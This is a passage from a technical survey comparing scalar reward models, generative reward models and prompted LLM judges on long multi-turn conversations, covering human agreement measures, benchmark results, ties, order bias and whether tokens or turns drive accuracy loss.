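Li and colleagues added about 31,000 of these pairs to 73,000 ordinary ones and trained a scalar reward model on the mixture. They then used it to pick the chatbot's reply at each of three turns. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged the resulting conversations better than those guided by a reward model trained without the extra pairs, and the advantage generally grew with the number of candidate replies.

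Gemini, not the reward model, compared the pairs of finished conversations in this experiment. Gemini had also written both sides of the added training conversations, so its preference may partly reflect its own standard for a good conversation.

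## Agreement between LLM judges and people on conversations

Each pair in RankJudge has a known answer because Tang and colleagues planted the flaws. But reward models and judges are supposed to predict people's preferences, which have no answer key. Researchers therefore ask several people to rate the same conversations and measure how often the judge agrees with them.

People may also agree less with each other as conversations get longer. In the peanut allergy example, one rater might remember the allergy and reject the satay recipe, while another looks only at the last few messages and prefers the recipe for its clear instructions. No judge can agree with both, so the fair standard for a judge is how often people agree with each other, which is usually well below 100% of the time.

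### Measures of agreement

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same answer. It can be high by chance when most items get the same label. If two raters each call 80% of replies satisfactory, they will agree on 68% of replies by chance alone (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Cohen's kappa, which Wang and colleagues used in their audit of agent trajectories, corrects for this chance agreement. A weighted kappa also gives partial credit for near misses, such as a 4 and a 5 on a five-point scale.

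Kappa can be misleadingly low when most items get the same label. In *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation* (2026), people agreed on 68% to 77% of items, but kappa was only 0.09 to 0.28 because about 80% of the items satisfied most raters. In *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026), two groups of people gave identical scores 97% of the time on one question, but kappa was −0.01. Nearly every item got the same score, so the agreement expected by chance was already about 97%.

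For numerical scores, researchers often use a rank correlation such as Spearman's, which is 1 if two raters put the items in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated. A judge that scores everything one point too high can still get a correlation of 1.

### How well people agree about long conversations

*Domain-Independent turn-level Dialogue Quality Evaluation via User Satisfaction Estimation* (2019), a study of Amazon's voice assistant Alexa, found that annotators agreed less with each other and with users when they rated the interaction so far than when they rated each reply. The correlation between annotators' ratings was 0.26 instead of 0.94, and their correlation with the users' own ratings was 0.36 instead of 0.76. The two tests used different turns and rating schemes, so the need to consider earlier turns may not fully explain these differences.

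Reading long conversations is also tiring. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues* (Lu, Jeuring and Gatt, 2025) found in a pilot that comparing replies at 23 turns could exhaust people, so each of its 38 participants rated only 11 or 12 turns. The conversations in *Beyond a Million Tokens* (2025) were too long to read in full, so annotators read 25 turns at the start, 25 in the middle, 25 near the end and some random ones. They agreed well on general qualities such as coherence (kappa 0.70 to 0.78), but two people could agree this well and both miss a detail, such as an allergy, in a turn they didn't read.

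People can disagree about the quality of a reply even when the conversation is short. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) had five people rate each candidate reply in scripted conversations. The history before a reply averaged 560 characters, and agreement between the raters averaged a kappa of 0.33. The LLM judge matched the most common human score on a rating scale 34% of the time when only two of the five people agreed, and 63% of the time when all five did.

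If people disagree more about long conversations, a judge's measured accuracy will fall with length even if the judge is equally accurate at every length. Suppose a judge picks the better reply 80% of the time at any length, and the human label is right for 80% of short conversations but 75% of long ones. If their errors are independent, measured accuracy is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% on short conversations and 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 65% on long ones.

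### The first and second turns of MT-Bench

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues compared LLM judges with people on MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions that each have one follow-up. A typical question asks for a travel blog post and then for a rewrite with every sentence starting with the letter A. GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared answers from six models.

| Who is compared | First turn | Second turn |
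|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and people, without ties | 85% | 85% |
| People with one another, without ties | 81% | 82% |
| GPT-4 and people, with ties | 66% | 66% |
| People with one another, with ties | 63% | 67% |

Zheng and colleagues found that agreement between GPT-4 and people did not fall on the second turn. They gave GPT-4 both full conversations in a single prompt because it had lost track of earlier replies when each turn had its own prompt.

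Zheng and colleagues counted a verdict as a tie if it changed when the answers swapped places, so the figures without ties, including the 85%, leave out many of the pairs that were hard for GPT-4 to judge. The 85% therefore doesn't show that GPT-4 was more reliable than people. Agreement also rose with the gap between the two chatbots, from about 70% for close pairs to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. People favoured strong models such as Claude and GPT-3.5 more on the second turn than on the first, so second-turn pairs may have been easier to judge, which could hide a small loss of agreement from the extra turn.

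### At least four turns and at least seven

*Amulet* (Ramnath, Mudgil and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct comparison of accuracy on conversations with different numbers of turns. It uses existing preference pairs in which two replies follow the same history, and measures accuracy on conversations with at least four user messages and again on those with at least seven. The evaluators were GPT-4o (August 2024) and three scalar reward models from the top of the RewardBench leaderboard.

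People labeled the pairs in Anthropic's helpfulness dataset. Language models helped produce the labels in the other two datasets, WildFeedback and Nectar. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Evaluator | Anthropic, 4+ | Anthropic, 7+ | WildFeedback, 4+ | WildFeedback, 7+ | Nectar, 4+ | Nectar, 7+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, verdict only | 57.6 | 53.3 | 75.1 | 75.0 | 75.8 | 79.7 |
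| GPT-4o, with explanation | 57.8 | 55.3 | 75.0 | 74.5 | 75.9 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o, with dialog acts | 60.2 | 58.8 | 72.7 | 72.8 | 76.9 | 79.1 |
| Skywork-Reward (8B) | 65.8 | 65.7 | 78.7 | 78.8 | 72.1 | 70.7 |
| QRM-Gemma-2 (27B) | 64.8 | 63.3 | 72.3 | 72.6 | 75.0 | 74.9 |
| INF-ORM (70B) | 67.4 | 66.1 | 84.1 | 84.3 | 77.7 | 77.6 |

On the human-labeled pairs, GPT-4o lost 4.3 points when it gave only a verdict and 2.5 when it also explained its choice. The scalar models lost between 0.1 and 1.5 points. The models showed no general decline on the other two datasets, and GPT-4o did better on the longer Nectar conversations.

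These figures understate the difference between shorter and longer conversations, because the "4+" group includes the conversations with seven or more user messages. If those made up a quarter of the group, GPT-4o's 57.6% would mean about 59.0% on conversations with four to six messages, and the gap would be 5.7 points.

Accuracy on human-labeled pairs may fall because people choose less consistently in longer conversations, which would fit the drop in all six rows. Ramnath and colleagues also found many pairs in which both replies were equally good, although the datasets don't allow ties. But noisier labels should affect all the evaluators, so they don't easily explain why GPT-4o, when giving only a verdict, lost more accuracy than the scalar models.

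The scoring rule may explain some of that difference. GPT-4o gets credit only if it picks the better reply in both orders, so random guessing scores 25%, compared with 50% for a scalar model. With the dialog-act prompt, GPT-4o was right in both orders on about 60% of the human-labeled pairs and picked a different reply in each order on another 15%. With half credit for that 15%, it would score about 68%, level with INF-ORM. GPT-4o may therefore have become less consistent in longer conversations without picking the worse reply more often.

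The dialog-act prompt makes the judge first label what each message does, such as asking a question, thanking or giving feedback. It reduced the loss on the human-labeled pairs to 1.4 points. Ramnath and colleagues also tried a sequence of prompts, moving to the next one whenever the judge gave different answers in the two orders. This raised accuracy on the conversations with four or more user messages to 66.2%, but mainly by resolving these contradictions, and only about 57% of the resolutions were correct, slightly better than chance.

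### Scores in later turns

An LLM judge's scores can also rise further above human scores as a conversation goes on. In *Enjoy Your Talk* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro and five people rated replies for empathy on a five-point scale. Gemini scored them 0.18 points above the human average in early turns and 0.50 points above it in late ones.

This drift matters when comparing conversations of different lengths, because the longer one has more late turns, which the judge scores more generously. However, the evidence is thin because people rated only 59 turns from 10 conversations. They could also see Gemini's scores, which may have pulled their ratings toward Gemini's and made the gap look smaller. Even so, they agreed with one another more than with Gemini. For empathy, weighted kappa was 0.79 between people and 0.71 between people and Gemini.

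In *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026), two of the researchers reviewed an LLM judge's verdicts on the original and revised versions of research reports, and agreed with at least 95% of them for each version. They checked only 30 criteria, all of which the judge had marked as met in the original and broken in the revision, so the check doesn't show how many broken criteria the judge missed.

The 23-turn role-play by Lu and colleagues is longer, but they didn't break down the judge's agreement by turn. For each turn, they compared the share of people who preferred the LLM's reply with the share of 50 Gemini 2.0 Flash verdicts that favored it. The correlation was 0.66, although with only 23 turns the true value could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.8. A judge's agreement with people can also depend heavily on who wrote the replies. When Gemini instead rated overall quality without examples,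 its ratings correlated with people's at 0.63 for human-written replies but not at all for the LLM's.

### Single turns and whole conversations in InterMT

*InterMT* has human ratings of individual turns and whole conversations. The conversations average about five images each, and about 42% have five or more turns. Six models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4.1, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored the same material with and without giving reasons.

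The models' scores correlated only weakly with people's, averaging 0.18 to 0.24 for turns and 0.09 to 0.19 for whole conversations. Some of the drop may come from the questions, because people rated turns and conversations on mostly different qualities. But the correlation also fell for every model, with or without reasons, on whether the images match the text, which was rated at both levels. That correlation was 0.26 to 0.36 for turns and 0.04 to 0.25 for whole conversations.

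When choosing between two candidates, the models were about as accurate on whole conversations (51% to 55%) as on single turns (50% to 54%). Since they were barely better than chance on single turns, their accuracy could hardly have fallen on whole conversations. Much of the difficulty may also come from judging images, so these results are weaker evidence about text-only chats.

### Participants' own ratings

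*Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues, 2026) compared LLM judges with the people who took part in the conversations. The study used 1,636 recorded calls between strangers, averaging 34 minutes. After each call, each participant answered survey questions about how it had gone, and the researchers turned the answers into a success score.

The four judges were open models with up to about 30 billion parameters. When they scored one conversation at a time, the best rank correlation with participants' ratings was 0.32, from Phi-4-Multimodal with audio input. Outside listeners might not do much better, since the Alexa annotators' ratings of the interaction so far correlated at only 0.36 with users' own ratings.

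The researchers also tested whether the judges could pick the more successful of two calls. In the "general" pairs, the two calls had clearly different success scores. The "extreme" pairs each combined one of the most successful calls with one of the least successful. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Judge | General, pointwise | General, pairwise | Extreme, pointwise | Extreme, pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
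| Qwen3.5-27B, text | 62.8 | 64.8 | 90.3 | 91.0 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal, audio | 66.3 | 50.0 | 93.6 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, text | 66.4 | 52.2 | 94.3 | 55.0 |
| Always choose the longer call | 61.3 | 61.3 | 83.2 | 83.2 |

Phi-4 and Qwen2.5 did well when they scored calls separately but were close to chance when they compared two calls, picking the first one about 90% of the time. Qwen3.5 did about equally well with both methods. Two full conversations exceeded the context windows of many models, so for audio the judges compared short segments, and the call that won more segments won overall. The extreme pairs reuse only 35 unsuccessful calls, so small differences between judges on these pairs mean little.

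On the general pairs, no judge beat the rule "choose the longer call" by more than about five points. Züfle and colleagues then tested the judges on 200 much shorter calls, averaging five minutes, in which a person booked or changed a flight with an AI system or a human agent. For these calls, choosing the *shorter* one identified the agent that handled the task better 65.0% of the time. The best judge reached 64.7%, while people agreed with the majority of the other raters 84.2% of the time.

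Length thus predicted success in opposite directions in the two datasets. A judge that scores long conversations higher would look accurate on the first and inaccurate on the second, however well it reads them. Züfle and colleagues don't report accuracy by length. Their calibration method uses 32 conversations to put different judges' scores on a common scale. It doesn't change how each judge ranks conversations, so it can't improve a judge's ability to tell which one went better.

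### Validation samples from conversation benchmarks

Developers of conversation benchmarks often compare their LLM judge's judgments with people's on a small sample. *ToolTurns* (2026) and *Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026) test agents that use tools or write code. *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025) and *MSI-Bench* (2026) cover spoken conversations, and *ES-MemEval* (2026) covers emotional support.

| Benchmark | What the judge assessed | Kappa with people |
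|---|---|---|
| *Audio MultiChallenge* | whether replies met written criteria | 0.87 |
| *Dialogue SWE-Bench* | naturalness | 0.70 |
| *ToolTurns* | whether the agent completed the task | 0.68 |
| *MSI-Bench* | whether replies met written criteria | 0.63 |
| *ES-MemEval* | replies by a model given the full history | 0.57 |
| *ToolTurns* | quality of the dialogue | 0.53 |
| *Dialogue SWE-Bench* | coherence of the dialogue | 0.51 |
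| *ES-MemEval* | replies by a model given retrieved excerpts | 0.19 |

Agreement tends to be higher on specific criteria than on the quality of a whole dialogue. *Dialogue SWE-Bench* attributes its lower figure for coherence partly to the difficulty of assessing an entire dialogue's logical flow. The lowest figure in the table makes agreement look worse than it was. The judge and the people gave identical scores to 86.7% of those replies, compared with 70% where kappa was 0.57, but most of the human scores were near the top of the scale.

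People sometimes agree with the judge at least as much as with one another. In *MSI-Bench*, kappa was 0.63 between the judge and people and 0.56 between people, but the people could see the judge's evidence and may have followed it. In *Useless but Safe?* (2026), kappa between people was only 0.06 on whether user messages sounded natural, so there was little human agreement to compare a judge against.

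A judge's kappa with people can also be about as high as people's kappa with each other, even though the judge makes different mistakes. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) used Llama 3.3 70B to classify how chatbots treated a claim when users disputed it in four-turn conversations. Kappa was 0.52 between the judge and a person and 0.54 between two people. But when two people chose the same label out of four, the judge chose it only 44.9% of the time. With only two labels, for keeping or dropping the claim, the judge matched them 85.2% of the time.

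LLM judges can agree poorly with people even when people agree with each other. In *StoryMI* (2026), a study of generated therapy conversations, people agreed well on whether the therapist followed the intended method (kappa 0.79), but LLM judges' scores had almost no correlation with theirs. The correlations for coherence and empathy were also near zero.

Some samples include fairly long conversations. *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors* (2026) had five people annotate 36 conversations averaging 30 turns. The LLM judge, o4-mini, agreed with the annotators about as much as they agreed with each other, but it was weaker at detecting three of the five kinds of inconsistency.

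*DialFork* (2026) also measured agreement on the turn where a fault began. On a scale where 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.82 between Qwen3.6-35B and the annotators and 0.89 between annotators. The comparison used only 25 conversations, so dividing them into short, medium and long groups would leave about eight in each.

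## Scalar reward models, generative reward models and prompted judges compared

In the direct comparisons so far, scalar reward models lost less accuracy with length than prompted judges did. Length had less effect on Skywork-Reward than on GPT-4o in Huang and colleagues' needle test. Scalar models' accuracy also fell more gradually as the agent trajectories in *Aligning Agents via Planning* grew longer, and it fell less than the accuracy of GPT-4o's plain verdicts on Ramnath and colleagues' longer human-labeled conversations.

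Besides whether they output a single number, the two types of evaluator differed in how much text they read at once, what they had to write, how developers had trained them, and whether they could reason before deciding. Any of these differences could produce the gap, so it doesn't show that outputting a single number makes an evaluator robust to length. GPT-4o is also a 2024 model, and the much newer GPT-5.6 showed no steady decline on the Long-RewardBench pairs up to 64,000 tokens.

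An evaluator can lose little accuracy as conversations grow and still be inaccurate on long ones. For example, an evaluator that scores 65% on both short and long conversations would be a worse choice for long conversations than one that falls from 90% to 80%.

### Similar accuracy on long responses

Huang and colleagues' main benchmark, Long-form RewardBench, tests both types on responses that average about 3,000 tokens. In four of its five parts (question answering, answers based on retrieved documents, chat and writing), the evaluator picks the best of four responses. In the fifth, it chooses between two worked mathematics solutions. Guessing would score about 32% overall. The table gives accuracy in percent for some of the evaluators, along with their scores on RewardBench 2.

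| Evaluator | Type | Long-form RewardBench | Mathematics part | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (3B) | scalar | 74.9 | 78.7 | 74.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | prompted | 74.6 | 78.4 | 72.3 |
| Claude Opus 4 | prompted | 74.4 | 80.1 | 76.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-RM | scalar | 74.4 | 72.3 | 76.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | prompted | 73.6 | 90.2 | 77.2 |
| INF-ORM (70B) | scalar | 72.7 | 69.2 | 76.5 |
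| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | prompted | 69.2 | 73.4 | 75.4 |
| GPT-4o | prompted | 60.9 | 73.1 | 64.9 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that scalar models do better overall, and 16 of the 22 evaluators on their leaderboard are scalar. But each score is uncertain by about two points either way, so the top five are effectively tied. The prompted judges are also old, dating from June 2024 to May 2025.

RewardBench 2 has much shorter texts, so comparing its scores with those on Long-form RewardBench gives a rough idea of how much accuracy falls with length. Across the 22 evaluators, both types average about 1.5 points lower on Long-form RewardBench. Huang and colleagues list one Skywork model at 74.5% on RewardBench 2, while Malik and colleagues put it at 84.1%. With the higher figure, the scalar models' average drop is 2.1 points. The two benchmarks have different tasks, so the size of the drop means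 little, but there is no sign here that either type loses more accuracy.

The labels for every part except mathematics reflect GPT-4o's opinion. It graded the responses against criteria it had written for each instruction, and Gemini 2.5 Pro checked the result. When GPT-4o was later tested without those criteria, its choice matched the label in only 47% to 60% of the sets. The better responses in these four parts are also at least 30% longer on average, so favoring longer responses would raise an evaluator's score.

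### How much each evaluator reads at once

A scalar model scores one response at a time, while a judge choosing the best of four has all four in its prompt. In the writing part, the best response averages 2,779 tokens and the others 2,090, so the judge processes about 9,000 tokens of responses at once and the scalar model between 2,000 and 2,800. For a pair of mathematics solutions, the judge processes about 12,000 tokens at once and the scalar model about 6,000.

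This difference could explain much of the scalar models' advantage on agent trajectories and in the needle test. Researchers could test this by plotting accuracy against the number of tokens in each prompt instead of the length of each response. If a judge comparing two 8,000-token responses lost about as much accuracy as a scalar model reading one 16,000-token response, the scalar models' advantage would come from their shorter prompts.

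The amount of text GPT-4o had to read can't explain the result on human-labeled conversations, though. Both replies there followed the same history, so GPT-4o read only one more reply than the scalar models did. A more likely reason is that GPT-4o was scored more strictly, since it had to pick the better reply in both orders.

Reading candidates together also makes their order matter. On MemoryRewardBench, Tang and colleagues found that most judges became inconsistent above 32,000 tokens, but that consistency also depended on how the two sets of notes differed. Judges chose the same set in either order when only one led to the right answer, but tended to favor whichever came first when both answers were right and only the quality of the notes differed.

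Judges seem to choose by the order of the candidates when they find no clear difference between them. This would happen more often when a long text makes the difference harder to find. A scalar model can't have this bias because it reads each candidate separately, but MemoryRewardBench includes no scalar models.

### Ties and unreadable verdicts

Huang and colleagues ran six prompted judges in two ways, first scoring each response separately and then choosing the best one from the set. The table shows overall accuracy in percent.

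| Judge | Scoring separately | Choosing from the set |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 58.9 | 74.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.1 | 74.6 |
| GPT-4o | 41.1 | 60.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.8 | 73.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 36.7 | 69.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29.2 | 69.0 |

GPT-4.1 was 21.5 points more accurate when choosing, even though it read up to four times as much text at once. At these lengths, the output format mattered more than the amount of input.

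The main reason is ties, which Huang and colleagues count as errors. On the sets with retrieved documents, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 6.8% when it graded each response separately, below the 25% expected from guessing. This doesn't mean it preferred a worse response in most of those sets, because a tie for the top grade also counted as an error.

Claude Opus 4 may be an exception. Its separate-scoring results on the five parts range from 66.4% to 82.5%, so they can't average to the 58.9% in the table. Weighted by the size of each part, they average about 73%, almost the same as when it chose from the set. If the five results are right, a strong prompted judge can score responses separately while losing little accuracy to ties.

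Ties may also become more common as text gets longer, since Aksoy and colleagues found that the same change lowered the score by fewer points in a longer document.

One remedy is a finer score. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, used the probability p(k) that the judge assigned to each grade k from 1 to 7 and calculated the average:

score = 1 × p(1) + 2 × p(2) + … + 7 × p(7)

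If a judge gives one response an 80% chance of a 6 and a 20% chance of a 5, the score is 5.8. If the chances are 60% and 40% for another response, its score is 5.6. The written grades would tie because 6 is the most likely grade for both. The method only works if the model's developer makes the probabilities available.

Generative reward models more often fail by giving an unreadable verdict. Selene-1-Mini produced 7.9% invalid outputs when it chose from a set of four responses and 71.2% when it scored the same responses one at a time. The inputs were shorter when it scored them, which points to overfitting to pairwise comparisons, as Huang and colleagues suggest, rather than an effect of length. Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-8B produced 68.8% invalid outputs when choosing and 73.9% when scoring.

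Judging by the scores, invalid outputs may not simply have counted as wrong. Skywork-Critic scored 24.3% with 73.9% of its outputs invalid. If those had counted as wrong, it would have had to be right in 93% of its valid outputs, far above anything on the leaderboard. Replacing each invalid output with a random pick would fit the score better, since guessing is expected to give 25%. On that assumption, Selene and RISE-Judge were each right about 60% of the time when they made a valid choice.

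Scalar models, which always return a fine-grained number, avoid both problems by design.

### Scalar models on Long-RewardBench

A scalar model always returns a number, which can also hide a failure. In the LongRM paper, Tang and colleagues tested two scalar models on Long-RewardBench before and after training them on long examples. The overall scores below come from the paper. The scores on pairs are averages of its seven task results, weighted by the number of pairs.

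| Evaluator | Overall | Overall, after training | Pairs | Pairs, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (8B, scalar) | 50.1 | 52.4 | 72 | 72 |
| GRM-Llama3-8B (scalar) | 47.6 | 50.5 | 56 | 59 |
| Qwen2.5-72B (prompted) | 42.7 | – | 63 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (prompted) | 40.9 | – | 59 | – |

Skywork scores well above GRM on the pairs, and GRM is only a little better than guessing. GRM is built on Llama 3, which has a context window of about 8,000 tokens, and the paper doesn't explain how it handled longer inputs. Llama-3-OffsetBias-8B, a generative judge with the same window, got about 15% of the pairs right and none of those at 16K or longer. A scalar model that received only part of each input would still get about half of the pairs right by chance. GRM and OffsetBias may therefore be about equally unable to read long inputs, even though their scores differ by 41 points.

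The pairs are a safer basis for comparison than the overall scores. Skywork picked the better response in 72% of the pairs but scored only 41.0% when ranking sets of two, which is the same task. A scalar model can't make formatting errors, so the ranking items probably have some faulty labels or a scoring problem.

Tang and colleagues say the scalar models gained little from training because they were already highly accurate and the amount of long training data was modest. Skywork gained almost ten points on questions about long documents but lost about seven each on summaries and safety. Its accuracy fell on four of the seven kinds of pairs and GRM's fell on five, although Tang and colleagues describe a consistent improvement across all tasks. Generative models gained between 5 and 16 points overall from similar training, partly because they started producing usable verdicts.

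Skywork was more accurate than Qwen and Gemini on these pairs, but the paper doesn't break the scalar results down by length, so it doesn't show whether Skywork lost less accuracy as the inputs grew.

### Scoring one candidate or comparing two

A judge that scores each conversation separately reads half as much at once as a judge that compares two, which could help with long conversations. RankJudge (Tang et al.) tested both methods on 100 pairs of conversations with 21 prompted judges. In the pointwise version, each judge scored each conversation from 1 to 10, and ties earned half credit.

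The two methods ranked the judges similarly but not identically, with a Spearman correlation of 0.809. Kendall's tau was 0.660, which means the methods ranked about 17% of the pairs of judges in opposite order. The small sample probably isn't the main reason for these differences, because ranking the judges on a random tenth of the pairwise results still gave a correlation above 0.95 with the full ranking.

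Tang and colleagues argue that comparing and scoring test different abilities. Comparing requires a judge to tell two conversations apart, while scoring requires it to apply a consistent standard to one conversation at a time. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the better conversations over four points higher than the flawed ones on average. For the three weakest judges, the gap was less than one point, which makes ties likely. The paper doesn't report which method was more accurate, or whether either lost less accuracy on longer conversations.

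Tripathi and colleagues argue against pairwise judging. They took pairs of answers from MT-Bench and recorded which one each of four open judge models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, preferred. Another model then rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, elaborate or polite without changing its content. The judges switched to the rewritten answer about 35% of the time when comparing pairs, but only 9% of the time when scoring each answer separately.

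Coarse scores may explain part of this difference. If an answer's grade doesn't change after the rewrite, the verdict can't change either. When Tripathi and colleagues gave the judges answers of equal quality, scores assigned separately tied in 85% to 93% of cases, while pairwise judges declared a tie in 2% to 7%.

But separate scoring could still detect real differences between answers. In another test, one answer followed three formatting instructions and the other broke at least one. Both methods could identify the better answer. When the worse answer also sounded assertive, pairwise accuracy fell sharply, especially if that answer broke only one or two instructions, while the accuracy of separate scoring hardly changed.

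Judging more than two answers together can cause further inconsistency. When two Llama 3 models ranked three answers, replacing one answer reversed the order of the other two in 7% to 17% of cases. The same effect could occur in judges that choose the best of four answers.

These results seem to contradict Long-form RewardBench, where choosing from the set beat separate scoring by 16 to 40 points. The disagreement is partly about whether a tie can be correct. When two answers are equally good, a tie is the correct verdict, and a pairwise judge that picks one is wrong. In Long-form RewardBench, every set has a single correct choice, so a tie is always an error. Tripathi and colleagues also didn't test long inputs or judges that reason before answering, so their work doesn't show which method is better for long conversations.

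### What differs between the training pairs

Most preference data does little to teach a reward model about earlier turns. When both candidate replies follow the same history, any part of the score that depends only on the history cancels out, so training on these pairs can't directly correct errors in that part. Those errors can still change which conversation scores higher when the model compares two whole conversations with different histories.

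Li and colleagues designed MUSIC (December 2025) to supply pairs of conversations that differ in several turns. For example, if the user asks for a dinner without peanuts, the assistant in the worse conversation might secretly receive a request for a quick dinner and answer that instead. Its reply reads well but may include peanuts.

Adding MUSIC pairs to the training data of a scalar reward model built on Gemma-2-9B improved the three-turn conversations it guided, as judged by Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models with and without these pairs trained for the same number of steps, so the gain didn't come from longer training. But the MUSIC model was trained on about 31,000 more distinct pairs, and Li and colleagues didn't test a model with as many extra pairs that differed only in the final turn. The MUSIC model also scored higher on RewardBench, which is mostly single-turn (87.2% against 85.7%), with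 its largest gain in reasoning (from 78.6% to 82.5%). Some of the benefit may therefore come from more varied data, regardless of the number of turns.

With its 2,048-token limit, the experiment also doesn't reach long conversations, which Li and colleagues leave to future work.

Huang and colleagues generated 30,000 preference pairs, divided them into four groups by response length, and trained scalar and generative reward models on each group. The scalar models scored about the same on Long-form RewardBench whichever group they trained on. The generative models tended to do better after training on longer responses. Their results also depended heavily on the underlying language model, and Qwen models scored well above Llama models.

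The two experiments are compatible. A scalar model may not need long training examples, but it may need examples that differ in more than the final turn. However, Huang and colleagues lengthened the responses rather than the conversation histories, and they measured overall accuracy, not how much accuracy falls as length grows. Their result therefore doesn't show that a scalar model trained on short chats can judge a reply after fifty turns.

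### Reasoning through long solutions

Prompted judges have their clearest advantage on long mathematics. The solutions in Long-form RewardBench average about 6,000 tokens. Of the 16 scalar models, 15 picked the correct solution in 65% to 73% of pairs, and the best reached 78.7%. Among the prompted judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 90.2%, but no other scored above 81%.

Huang and colleagues attribute the advantage to reasoning. A scalar model must produce its score in a single pass through the text, whereas a prompted judge can write out intermediate steps and check a calculation before deciding. But GPT-4.1 did no better than the best scalar model, so being able to write out steps isn't enough to give a judge the advantage.

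A high score here doesn't necessarily mean a judge can find an error in a long text. The labels depend on whether each solution is correct, so a judge may be able to solve the problem itself and compare final answers, ignoring thousands of tokens of working. This shortcut wouldn't work in the peanut allergy example, because the judge has to read the conversation to learn about the user's allergy.

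Tests that run the same judge with and without reasoning give more direct evidence, but their results are mixed. In Fan and colleagues' test on agent trajectories, Gemini 3 Flash lost fairly little accuracy on the longest trajectories when it used reasoning, and much more when it didn't. In Subramanian's test on Long-RewardBench, GPT-5.6 did about as well without reasoning as with it at most lengths. Reasoning may help more when a judge has to check every step than when it has to choose between two answers.

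### Which type loses least

Scalar models have the best record so far, but mainly against prompted judges from 2024 and 2025 that often had to read more text at once. Some of the scalar models' apparent robustness comes from avoiding ties, order effects and unreadable verdicts, rather than from reading long text better. A fixed output format doesn't guarantee robustness, since the decision model Kev-4B always gave a valid answer on Long-RewardBench but still lost accuracy beyond 4K. No study seems to have compared current scalar models with current prompted judges on the same long conversations with equally long prompts.

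| Evaluator | What lengthens its input | Typical failure | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | history and one response | misjudges long mathematics solutions | Huang and colleagues |
| Scalar reward model | history and one response | scores near chance without any visible error | Tang and colleagues (LongRM) |
| Generative reward model | history and the responses it reads together | gives unreadable verdicts outside its trained format | Huang and colleagues |
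| Prompted judge, scoring separately | history and one response | gives several responses the same grade | Huang and colleagues |
| Prompted judge, comparing | history and every candidate | changes its verdict when the order changes | Tang and colleagues (MemoryRewardBench) |
| Prompted judge, comparing | history and every candidate | prefers a more assertive or elaborate style (short inputs only) | Tripathi and colleagues |

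## Whether tokens or turns cause the loss

A long conversation usually differs from a short one in several ways. While the user with the peanut allergy plans a week of dinners, the conversation gains tokens and turns, the topic moves from curries to shopping lists, and the message about the allergy falls further back. The chatbot also has more chances to make a mistake that stays in the history. If a judge then prefers the satay recipe, any of these changes could be the reason.

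The remedy depends on what causes the loss of accuracy. If the cause is the number of tokens, developers can remove pasted documents and tool output before the judge reads the conversation. If it is the number of turns, joining messages together might help. If the cause is old mistakes and abandoned plans, shortening the history helps only if it removes them.

Sorting real conversations by length can't show whether tokens or turns cause the loss. In Ramnath and colleagues' comparison, for example, the conversations with seven or more user messages probably also had more tokens and more changes of topic.

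### What each explanation predicts

Researchers can separate the effects of length, number of turns, and content by changing one at a time. They can split the same text into more turns, add harmless filler without adding turns, or change the content of the history while keeping its length and number of turns fixed.

| Suspected cause | Same text, more turns | More filler, same turns | Same length and turns, more mistakes or changes of plan |
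|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tokens | no change | less accurate | no change |
| Number of turns | less accurate | no change | no change |
| Distance to the key message | no change | less accurate if the filler comes after the key message | no change |
| Content of the history | no change | no change | less accurate |

Several causes may act together, and they are hard to separate because each extra turn normally includes a reply, which adds tokens and may contain an error.

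### Accuracy by number of turns in Plan-RewardBench

*Aligning Agents via Planning* provides the most direct evidence on evaluators. It reports their accuracy on pairs of agent trajectories by number of turns and by number of tokens. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

| Turns | Prompted judges | Scalar reward models | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 60.2 | 56.8 | 3.4 |
| 6–15 | 62.5 | 58.0 | 4.5 |
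| 16–20 | 71.8 | 64.8 | 7.0 |
| 21–30 | 64.2 | 57.8 | 6.4 |
| 31 or more | 65.8 | 52.0 | 13.8 |

Both types of evaluator are most accurate at 16 to 20 turns. Beyond 30 turns, the scalar models are barely better than chance, but the judges are still more accurate than at one to five turns. But when conversations are sorted by tokens instead of by turns, the judges' accuracy falls more steeply than the scalar models'.

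The two results may apply to different kinds of pairs. Trajectories in the hard multi-turn planning set average about 245 tokens per turn, not counting the tool descriptions. At that rate, a judge comparing two 31-turn trajectories reads roughly 17,000 tokens, well below the 32,000 tokens above which the judges' accuracy fell sharply. Judges may stay accurate over many turns as long as the turns are short.

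Token count could also explain the scalar models' low score. At the same rate, one 31-turn trajectory and its tool descriptions come to about 9,000 tokens. Two of the six scalar models in the main results are built on Llama 3 and Gemma 2, whose 8,000-token windows may have cut off the longest trajectories.

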